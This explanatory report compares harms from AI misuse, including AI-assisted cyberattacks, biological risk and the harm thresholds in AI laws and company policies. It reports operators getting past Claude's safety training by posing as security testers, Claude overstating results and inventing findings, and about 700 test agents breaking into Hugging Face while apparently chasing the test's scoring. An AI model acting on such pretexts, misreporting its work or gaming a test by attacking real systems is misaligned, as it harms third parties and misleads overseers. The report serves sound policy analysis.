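
Thefts of money can also be very large. According to a November 2026 headline on NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026), the FBI blamed North Korea for a record $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It is unclear whether AI was involved, and the theft, like fraud, would mostly be a transfer of wealth.

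Cyberattacks have also contributed to deaths, though very few are known. King's College Hospital in London said in 2025 that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had been a factor in one patient's death.

Estimates of the yearly cost of all cybercrime vary widely, because some count only reported losses and others add lost business and repairs. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cite an estimate in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For ransomware alone, companies reported $32 million in losses to the FBI in 2025, in about 3,600 complaints. The FBI warns that this figure is artificially low, because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and some victims give no figure. Sixteen of the ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and none of those reported any losses.

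### Spies with an AI model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first well-documented case of AI carrying out most of a real intrusion. In September 2025, the company detected a group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, using its AI model Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

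Human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as going from scouting a target to breaking in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the rest by itself. The operators had got past its safety training by claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defenses. Claude's reports overstated its findings and sometimes included invented ones, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

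PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes skepticism about the claim that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and a company that sells AI models may benefit from making them sound powerful. But the size of the harm doesn't depend on that percentage. The spies tried about 30 targets, got into a few, and took information.

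In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. Models could not reliably manage a long series of steps. They issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help.

### Tests on simulated networks

That obstacle became much smaller within the year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks, called "cyber ranges", that models try to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next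 best model.

By May, Mythos had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It had also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs power stations and factories, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI cautioned at the time that these results did not show how models would perform against defended networks.

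AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. It has much stronger security, and its designers left no deliberate way in. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken administrative control of the research systems in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing in a typical run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may be for a single fast run.

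The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff watching for intruders, and one important Windows defense was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organizations now use.

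AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve the results. The models may therefore be more capable than the test shows, though a real company with an alert security team may still be much harder to break into than Zero Energy.

The cyberattack tests measure whether a model can gain access, not how much damage would follow. A model passed Zero Energy by obtaining one administrator's credentials, and the exercise ended there. In a real attack, the damage would begin after that point, and its size would depend on what the attacker wanted and how quickly the victim could respond.

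### Criminal use in 2026

By late 2026, attackers were using AI on hundreds of targets at a time. Many use ARTEX, a free tool that a Chinese developer released in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which an organization hires people to attack its own systems and find weak points. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents carry it out. ARTEX contains no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Chinese models are the most common on attackers' machines, partly because they are cheap and rarely refuse requests.

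The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October because of widespread abuse, but copies still circulate. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool. The FBI warned in an alert on 13 November that some intruders had gained privileged access less than three hours after picking a target, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

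iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists the outcomes of four cases:

- After compromising a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, a group aligned with the Chinese state tried to enter the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. It got into at least 162.
- A Chinese-speaking attacker exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people at three South Korean banks.
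- South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organizations and stealing about 8.2 million records.
- A Chinese espionage group went after more than 200 organizations in 14 countries and breached at least nine.

Where attempts and successes were both reported, the success rates are low, at about 7 per cent for the ConnectWise customers and less than 5 per cent for the espionage group. These are minimum figures, since some victims may not know that anyone broke in. Some accounts of the ConnectWise case say the attackers had access to 2,250 organizations, but NDTV Profit and iAfrica both describe these as attempts. Counting them all as successful would make the incident 14 times larger.

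A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little effort. A team that can attack 20 organizations a year with a 5 per cent success rate will breach one on average. If AI lets the same team attack 2,000 at the same success rate, it will breach about 100. Total harm can therefore grow even if the damage to each victim stays the same.

It is harder to say how many of these victims would have been safe without AI. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) between 2024 and 2025. They thought its contribution to the trend in data theft over the same period was limited and probably less important than other causes. Better detection can also make attacks look more frequent when they aren't.

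The ARTEX cases are stronger evidence because investigators can show that AI took part. They have found the tool on attackers' own servers, and Check Point got into the databases of ten badly configured copies. Investigators still can't show what would have happened without AI. A state-backed espionage group was breaking into companies long before ARTEX and would presumably have attacked some of the same targets. The seven suspects in South Korea may have depended on the tool more, since the FBI says it enables people with minimal expertise to run complex attacks, but nobody has published a comparison of what they could do with and without it.

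### What limits the damage

None of the known AI-assisted attacks has done damage on the scale of NotPetya, partly because spies want to stay unnoticed and extortionists need a victim who can still pay. Most of the cases above are data thefts. Customers whose records are copied may suffer from fraud or exposure for years, but the company can keep operating, so the theft does not disrupt the wider economy.

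When attackers destroy something, it is mostly data and software, which people can restore. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Its recovery was partly luck, because the only surviving copy of the data that controlled access to its network was in an office in Ghana that had lost power before the malware could reach it. Companies can avoid depending on such luck by keeping a tested backup disconnected from the network.

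Shutdowns are especially costly for carmakers because a stopped production line also stops the suppliers. In 2025, a cyberattack halted production at Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates cyberattacks by cost, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, spread across more than 5,000 organizations, including suppliers and dealers. The loss largely stopped growing once the factories were running again.

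Installing fixes for known weaknesses, or patching, limits how many machines an attack can reach. Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness behind WannaCry two months before the attack, and computers with the fix installed were safe from the worm's main way of spreading. Using a mix of operating systems also limits an attack's reach. NotPetya and WannaCry ran on Windows, so other systems kept working.

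After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, monitor their systems continuously, keep tested backups, and make sure they can cut off an infected system while keeping essential services running. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes him as conceding that none of this is new.

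AI weakens some of these protections more than others. If an intruder can gain control within three hours, a security team that meets once a week will be too late, and a patch that takes a week to install may not be in place in time. Backups are less sensitive to speed, because a company can restore its data however long the attack took, as long as the attacker didn't reach the backups too. Defenders can also use the same AI abilities to find and repair weaknesses first, and it is unclear which side gains more overall.

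### What could remove the limit

The limit on harm depends on victims being able to recover within weeks, with help from people and suppliers who are not in trouble themselves. An attack would have to prevent that kind of recovery to do much more harm.

Shared software is one way this could happen. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded thousands of flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. This was an accident, and technicians repaired most of the machines within days. An attacker who controlled such an update could have erased data. Most organizations with good backups would still recover, but they would all need the same specialists at the same time, so a repair that normally takes a week could take much longer.

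Self-spreading code makes this worse, because the attacker no longer has to choose the victims. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but did much of its damage elsewhere. A worm that used AI to find a new way into each system it reached would make patching and variety among systems much less useful. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described experimental malware that contacted an AI service while it ran, so the service's provider could stop it by closing the account. Putting a model inside the malware would avoid this, but the available models were too large. An attacker can also avoid a shutdown by the provider by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on machines that no AI provider controls. The malware still has to stay in contact with those machines.

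The cyberattacks that could kill the most people are those on power and water systems. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but operators restored it within about six hours by going to the substations and switching the equipment by hand. An attack that physically damaged large transformers would be much harder to recover from, because replacements can take more than a year to arrive. Hospitals, water pumps, fuel supply, food storage and repair crews all need electricity. A blackout that lasted months over a large region could kill many thousands of people and would cost far more than $10 billion.

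There is little evidence that AI has brought such an attack closer in practice. The industrial system in AISI's May tests was a simulation, and a model defeated it in fewer than half its attempts. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that Iran had used a Chinese AI model in cyberattacks that knocked out refrigeration at French supermarkets. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) notes that he gave no evidence for the link to a Chinese model. If he was right, an AI-assisted attack has already had physical effects, though far smaller ones than a regional blackout would have.

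Even a very bad attack on infrastructure would probably not devastate civilization in Bostrom's sense, because it would have to hit many countries at once and prevent them from recovering for years. But attackers caused the largest loss so far, $10 billion, without help from AI, so future losses could be larger.

### Biological attacks

No mass-casualty biological attack with AI help is on record, so there is no typical incident or yearly total to report. Even without AI, biological attacks have been rare and mostly small. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States.

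A pathogen could do great harm because it can spread from person to person. People can't be patched or restored from a backup as computers can, and a vaccine takes months at best. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and an engineered pathogen could be worse.

With no cases to count, the best available evidence on biological weapons comes from tests of whether AI helps with the work of making them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a recent model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. The study tested knowledge, but making a weapon also requires equipment, controlled materials and practical laboratory skill.

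A randomized trial published in February 2026 tested whether 153 novices, some with access to language models and the rest with only the internet, could complete a core sequence of laboratory tasks. In the language-model group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, so the models gave no measurable advantage in completing it.

These percentages are based on very few successes. If the two groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. By the usual statistical standard, that result is compatible with the models making success anywhere from about three-quarters less likely to almost three times as likely, so the trial can't rule out a substantial relative benefit. It is better evidence of how often novices with AI succeed overall. About 95 per cent of them failed, and even a generous reading of the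 data puts their true success rate at no more than about one in eight.

The trial's results also call for caution because it used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, as AISI's cyber tests show for a different skill. The trial tested novices, not a semi-skilled team like the one in Bostrom's bio-doom example. AI might help such a team more than it helps novices, because the team could act on its advice, or less, because the team already knows more. A small increase in the chance of success would matter far more here than in any other category, because one success could kill millions.

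### The kinds of harm compared

The table covers harm with AI involvement, except where it says otherwise.

| Kind of harm | Size per incident | Number of incidents | Upper limit for one incident | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and harassment | Usually one victim, with little or no financial loss | Unknown, probably millions of victims in total | Severe harm to one person, including death; one service can affect very many people | Surveys and reported cases, with no reliable totals |
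| Fraud | About $40,000 on average in the FBI's data | 22,364 complaints to the FBI in 2025 | What the victim can transfer; about $25 million in the Arup case | Good on reported losses, poor on how much AI caused |
| Cyberattacks | Anything from a failed attempt to millions of stolen records; few have a price | Hundreds of organizations breached or attacked in the known ARTEX cases | More than $10 billion for NotPetya, without AI; higher if power or water failed for months | Good on individual cases and tests, poor on total losses and on what AI added |
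| Biological attack | No mass-casualty case | None on record | No practical limit below a global pandemic | One small trial with mid-2025 models, and tests of knowledge |

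## Minimum harm levels in AI laws and company rules

The general definitions of AI misuse set no minimum size, but some laws and company policies cover only harm above a stated level. Fifty-one deaths are enough to meet that level under the laws of three American states. OpenAI's main safety policy covers harm to thousands of people. Both levels are far below Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths.

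### Three state laws

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

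The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm of a certain size. The minimum is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or property losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

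- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out lawful activity of the federal government and harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as loss of property.

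New York and Illinois have copied this definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both use its two minimums, its rule about a single incident and its list of conduct. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York act in 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

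Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although large developers in Illinois have until 2028 to publish their plans and begin yearly independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because the big developers operate in all three states.

Since the definition is about risk, a developer has duties before anyone has been hurt. After an incident, it must tell the state within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states. For some incidents, the minimum harm is much lower. A single injury makes it a "critical safety incident" if it results from the developer losing control of a model or from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works). When a criminal misuses a model that is working normally, the developer generally has to report the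 harm only if it passes the 50-person or $1 billion level.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets no numerical minimum for harm. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) summarizes as effects that can spread at scale and affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society more broadly. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that measures training computation rather than harm.

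A Code of Practice that accompanies the Act names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes cyber offense as "large-scale" and sophisticated attacks, and manipulation counts only if it targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A single telephone scam is therefore outside the four risks, but the Code sets no threshold at which a series of scams would count.

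This makes the EU rule more flexible and harder to apply. Emmerson and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify which tests would give meaningful evidence about the risks. They collected test questions from 19 public benchmarks and reworded them or put them into a realistic setting. A human rater judged that 83 per cent of a sample of the new versions still tested the same harm. The rate was lowest for manipulation, probably because whether persuasion is harmful depends so much on wording and context.

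### Company policies

The higher of OpenAI's two thresholds is in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on the most dangerous capabilities, and applies to "severe harm". A footnote defines this as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, set the same dollar amount for economic damage but referred only to "many individuals" for victims.

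The lower threshold is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. This is a little narrower than California's wording, which also counts serious injuries. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may use different definitions because it reflects the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

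A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California's law without posing a risk of severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Suppose a model could help someone cause an industrial accident that kills 200 people. If the conduct is on California's list, the law requires OpenAI to address that risk, but 200 deaths are too few to count as severe harm under its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI uses a severity threshold to choose which capabilities to worry about, but in practice it decides which safeguards a model needs by testing those capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that on 1 September 2026 the company rated its model Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity because the model could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating did not require evidence that Astra had caused, or would cause, hundreds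 of billions of dollars in damage.

The figures may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company was still using the "High" and "Critical" levels on 5 November, when it released a specialized model.

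Other developers have similar policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of the devastation it was meant to prevent. Anthropic has since rewritten it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is based mainly on capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

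### The levels compared

| Rule | People harmed | Money | How the harm is counted | What the rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Single incident | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber offense, manipulation, loss of control |
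| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | The definition doesn't specify | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Effects that can spread at scale | The same four risks as in the Frontier Governance Framework |
| Type-1 vulnerability | 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.245 billion dead | World output down by more than half for over a decade | Total harm from one technology | Any technology that malicious individuals or small groups could use |

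The harms that the state laws call catastrophic are much closer in size to a serious train crash than to the end of civilization. The Type-1 death benchmark is about 25 million times the states' minimum and, if "thousands" means at least 2,000, about 600,000 times OpenAI's higher one. The gap is smaller for money, but losing half of world output for ten years would still cost about 500,000 times the $1 billion in the state laws.

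### One incident or the total

Suppose criminals use AI agents that work without meaningful human supervision to carry out 10,000 cyberattacks in a year, and each attack costs its victim $1 million. The total damage is $10 billion, but none of the attacks reaches the $1 billion minimum in the state laws. A single attack by another group that costs $1.2 billion would reach it, even though the first group did more than eight times as much damage.

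OpenAI's higher threshold would exclude both cases. The $1.2 billion attack falls far short of "hundreds of billions" of dollars, and so do the first group's attacks, which total $10 billion. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, it would take 200,000 attacks at $1 million each to reach it. The EU rule might cover both cases, because each is large in scale in one sense or the other, but a regulator would have to judge that without a numerical threshold.

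The single-incident rule makes the most practical difference for fraud. At the 2025 rate, AI-related losses reported to the FBI would pass $1 billion in less than 14 months, but that total would combine 25,000 average cases. Even the Arup fraud, at about $25 million, was a fortieth of the required size. A theft as large as the $6 billion taken from Binance would qualify if a frontier model had carried it out unsupervised, but very few victims hold that much money.

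The laws do not define "incident", which matters when one action harms many victims. In the ConnectWise case, attackers got into at least 162 organizations through one backup service. If each had lost $10 million, the total would have been $1.62 billion. A prosecutor could call this one incident because it began with one compromised service. The developer's lawyers could call it 162 separate break-ins, each causing far less than the minimum harm the laws require.

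Insurers have disputed the same problem in court. The World Trade Center's leaseholder had insured it for about $3.5 billion "per occurrence", and after the 2001 attacks the leaseholder and the insurers disagreed about whether the two plane crashes were one occurrence or two. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, depending on the wording of their policies.

A law could avoid this by counting the total damage from a campaign of attacks. California's earlier AI bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have done this for critical infrastructure such as power and water. Its minimum was $500 million in damage, which could come from a series of cyberattacks. Under such a rule, the 10,000 attacks would count if they were part of one series against infrastructure, but not if unconnected criminals had chosen the targets.

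Adding up all the harm done with a model, whoever did it, would solve this problem but create others. Someone would have to choose the period to count, as with Bostrom's threshold. If the minimum were $1 billion, the 1,001st attack would cross it, even though it was no different from the thousand before it. Nobody would be well placed to notice this. The developer can see some of what users ask its model to do but not what the victims lose. Victims often can't tell which model the attackers used, or whether they used one at all.

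### Deaths or money

All the rules that contain figures treat deaths and money as alternatives, so a disaster has to meet only one of the two thresholds. This makes sense for attacks like the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed or sickened 22 people, well short of 50, but caused more than $1 billion in damage by an FBI estimate. If a model gave expert help with a similar attack, a rule that counted only casualties would not cover it. The money test could, at least if decontaminating buildings counts as property damage.

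Under the state laws, deaths and property damage can't be combined to reach the minimum. An incident that hurts nobody and destroys $1.01 billion of property qualifies, but one that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property doesn't, even though most people would think it was much worse.

The pairs of numbers also equate lives with very different amounts of money. The states' figures work out at $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. If we take OpenAI's figures to be 2,000 people and $200 billion, the amount is $100 million per person. Bostrom's figures come to about $400,000 per death, which is 1/250 of OpenAI's amount. US regulators have commonly valued preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million.

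The history of SB 53 also suggests that the figures are partly arbitrary. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill gives the minimum as more than 100 people or more than $1 billion. Legislators later halved the number of people but left the dollar amount unchanged, which doubled the implied value of each person from $10 million to $20 million. They may have had a good political reason for the change, but it can't have reflected a real doubling in the value of a life.

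This objection is weaker than it looks, since a legislator can want developers to prepare for 51 deaths and for $1 billion in damage without believing that they are equally bad. The figures would have to be comparable only if the law added them together. For example, it could divide the number of people harmed by 50 and the damage in dollars by a billion, and count any incident where the sum is more than one:

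**people harmed ÷ 50 + damage ÷ $1 billion > 1**

The incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage would score 1.8 and easily qualify. But the rule would be more complicated, and it would have to state how much property damage counts as equal to a death, which few politicians would want to defend.

The thresholds also count different types of loss. OpenAI's higher threshold refers to "economic damage", which would presumably include lost production, while the state laws refer to property. They define property to include "intangible property", so erased data may count, but it is less clear that a carmaker's lost sales would. Lost production made up much of the £1.9 billion that the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost the British economy.

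The dollar amounts are also not adjusted for inflation. At 3 per cent inflation a year, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $740 million in today's money, so smaller disasters will gradually qualify. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

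### Which harms are on the list

Under the state laws, harm of the required size counts only if it comes from conduct on the list. The rule about human supervision excludes much of what people usually mean by misuse. Human operators directed the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. If a campaign run the same way did $2 billion in damage, it probably wouldn't be a catastrophic risk under California's law, because humans oversaw it, even though they were the attackers. The law doesn't define how much supervision is "meaningful". An attack might count as unsupervised if the attacker types in a goal and leaves the agents alone, but it might not if the attacker checks their work every hour.

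The clause on weapons of mass destruction has no such condition, and the model only has to give expert-level assistance. The legislature may have wanted the cyberattack clause to cover what AI systems do by themselves and to leave human hackers to the criminal law. But then whether the same harm counts can depend on how closely the attacker supervised the model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is broader, because it covers models that make large attacks easier for malicious people, whether or not anyone supervises the model.

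Manipulation is on the European list but not the American one. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it moved such risks to its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which has to satisfy the EU Code, includes manipulation but has no developed set of levels for it. OpenAI considers monitoring after release more useful against influence operations than testing beforehand. A minimum in deaths or dollars would be hard to apply to manipulation, since an operation that swings an election may kill nobody and destroy no property.

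None of the lists include sexual deepfakes, and even the Grok episode has no obvious place in a rule about deaths, property and weapons. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers some of this harm by making it a crime to publish even one sexual deepfake of someone without their consent.

### Reasons for and against a minimum

The main purpose of a minimum is to keep developers focused on the largest harms. OpenAI chose a high bar so that the worst risks would "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and it has other safeguards for smaller harms. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly contrasts the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers with more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. Without a minimum, a developer's risk assessment would have to cover plagiarism as well as pandemics, and there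 would be far more cases of plagiarism. The state laws add to other legal duties, so a fraud that is too small for SB 53 is still a crime.

A minimum also makes the law easier to enforce. A developer can't report an incident within 72 hours unless it can tell that one has happened, and a disaster with 51 deaths has a date, a place and a list of victims. Investigators can then examine one chain of events to determine whether the model materially contributed. With 10,000 small attacks, they would have to investigate each one or rely on a sample, and some of the victims would have been attacked without AI. Even with a single large incident, it could be very hard to establish how much difference the model made if, for example, a team of 20 hackers used it to write some of their code.

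The argument from focus is weaker when other laws work badly. Criminal law already prohibits all 10,000 attacks in the example, but the attackers may be abroad and impossible to arrest, and the developer may be the only party who could have made the attacks much harder. Because the minimum applies to each incident separately, the AI laws do not require the developer to do so, even though the total damage is ten times the figure that the legislature called catastrophic.

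How much a minimum harm level matters depends on whether safeguards against attacks above it also prevent smaller ones. In cybersecurity, they often should. The second of three cyber tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes models that can "automate and scale the volume of existing cyberattacks", and a safeguard against that ability would stop many $1 million attacks as well as the occasional $1 billion one. The overlap is much smaller for fraud, because a scammer needs little more than fluent writing or a convincing voice. Ordinary models already provide these abilities, and nobody would restrict them to prevent a catastrophe.

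## Whether widely spread, limited harms belong in either class

If people use AI to carry out ten thousand cyberattacks that each cause $1 million in damage, the attacks are clearly AI misuse, even though none reaches the minimum harm in the AI laws. It is less clear whether they could ever amount to easy-destruction risk, which depends on how much harm they do in total, what the attackers want, and whether each attack makes the next one worse.

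### Attacks with and without a malicious user

An automated attack counts as misuse if a person set out to do harm with it, no matter how much of the work the AI system does by itself. Someone who types a goal into ARTEX and lets the agents run unattended has still chosen the goal.

Widely spread, limited harm falls outside AI misuse only if nobody meant to do harm. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organization METR investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that about 700 agents had taken part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. There was no malicious user, so the attack was not misuse, even though a criminal might have done much the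 same thing. In Bengio and colleagues' scheme, it is closer to a malfunction.

### A 120-fold gap

Estimates of the yearly cost of all cybercrime run to hundreds of billions of dollars. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so Bostrom's economic benchmark is a loss of more than $60 trillion a year for over a decade. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, the benchmark's yearly loss is more than 120 times as large, and AI plays a part in only some cybercrime.

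Even this comparison makes cybercrime look closer to the benchmark than it is. Part of the $500 billion is money that moved from victims to criminals, which doesn't reduce output. Another part is spending on repairs and security, which GDP counts as output. Bostrom's benchmark also requires output to fall, and the world already produces its $120 trillion despite cybercrime, so continued losses of $500 billion a year wouldn't lower output from its present level.

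Losses could grow, but people would change their behavior long before losses reached $60 trillion. A company that loses more from being online than it gains will disconnect whatever it can. Projections that leave this out are therefore a poor guide. On such projections, losses would reach $60 trillion in about seven years if they doubled every year. If they grew by 26 per cent a year, as the losses reported to the FBI did in 2025, they would take about 21 years, assuming that world output stayed the same.

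Bostrom's rule for Type-1 allows for limited harm per attack if the attack is easy enough, but by "moderate" harm he means the destruction of a city. At $1 million per attack, reaching the benchmark would take 60 million successful attacks a year, or about 164,000 a day, and attackers would probably run out of victims with that much to lose. More attacks of the present kind probably wouldn't be enough. Attacks could reach the benchmark if they hit something that millions of people depend on, if victims couldn't repair the damage for years, or if each attack left the world less able to cope with the next.

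### Money and the apocalyptic residual

The Type-1 class depends on the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom writes that only someone with "quite unusual values" would choose to blow up a city at great personal risk. Most cybercriminals, by contrast, want money, and many run little risk because they live in countries that won't arrest them.

Bostrom's list of people who would destroy cities in the "easy nukes" story includes extortionists, so the two groups may not be as separate as this suggests. In a note to that passage, he says that malicious hackers have many of the same motives. Some have been willing to cut off a city's vital services for ransom, and others seem to have acted out of political ideology or curiosity. He adds that cyberattacks are "dramatically less destructive" than nuclear weapons, which means far more people must be willing to hack than to use a nuclear bomb. The social and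 psychological factors may still be similar.

Someone who wants money therefore still belongs in the residual if they would go ahead even if the result was devastation. Most ransomware gangs presumably wouldn't, if only because they need a working economy in which to spend the ransom. So we can't estimate the danger of a future cyberweapon by multiplying its destructive power by the number of today's hackers. If 100,000 people now carry out cyberattacks for money, and one in a thousand of them would black out a continent for it, the relevant number is 100, which could still be plenty.

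An attacker might also devastate civilization by mistake, since malware can spread far beyond its target, as NotPetya did. Suppose a gang released a worm to extort money from companies, and it wrecked the control systems of power stations around the world. Type-0 doesn't fit, because Bostrom reserves it for technologies that normally responsible people decide to use after ordinary scrutiny. Type-1 might fit, since Bostrom describes the residual as people who "would act in ways that destroy civilization". This includes the gang if it refers to what people do, but not if it refers to what they are knowingly prepared to do. The first reading is more useful, because the remedy is to stop a small group before it acts, whether or not the group intends to destroy civilization.

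If a government devastated its enemies' infrastructure for military advantage, that would be an example of Type-2a, because a powerful actor would be responding to an incentive. So a cyberattack could devastate civilization without being easy destruction in Bostrom's sense.

### Why Type-2b fits poorly too

Type-2b looks more promising, because in this type small harms add up. Bostrom defines it as a level of technology at which "a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action" and the combined effect is civilizational devastation. His example is a hypothetical, worse version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No one in that world could devastate civilization alone or would need to want to. People would drive cars and cut down trees for ordinary reasons,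 such as money, status and convenience.

Cyberattacks have some of these features. Each does limited damage, the usual motive is money, and most attackers don't coordinate. But Type-2b requires the same total harm as Type-1, so the 120-fold gap excludes cyberattacks from Type-2b too.

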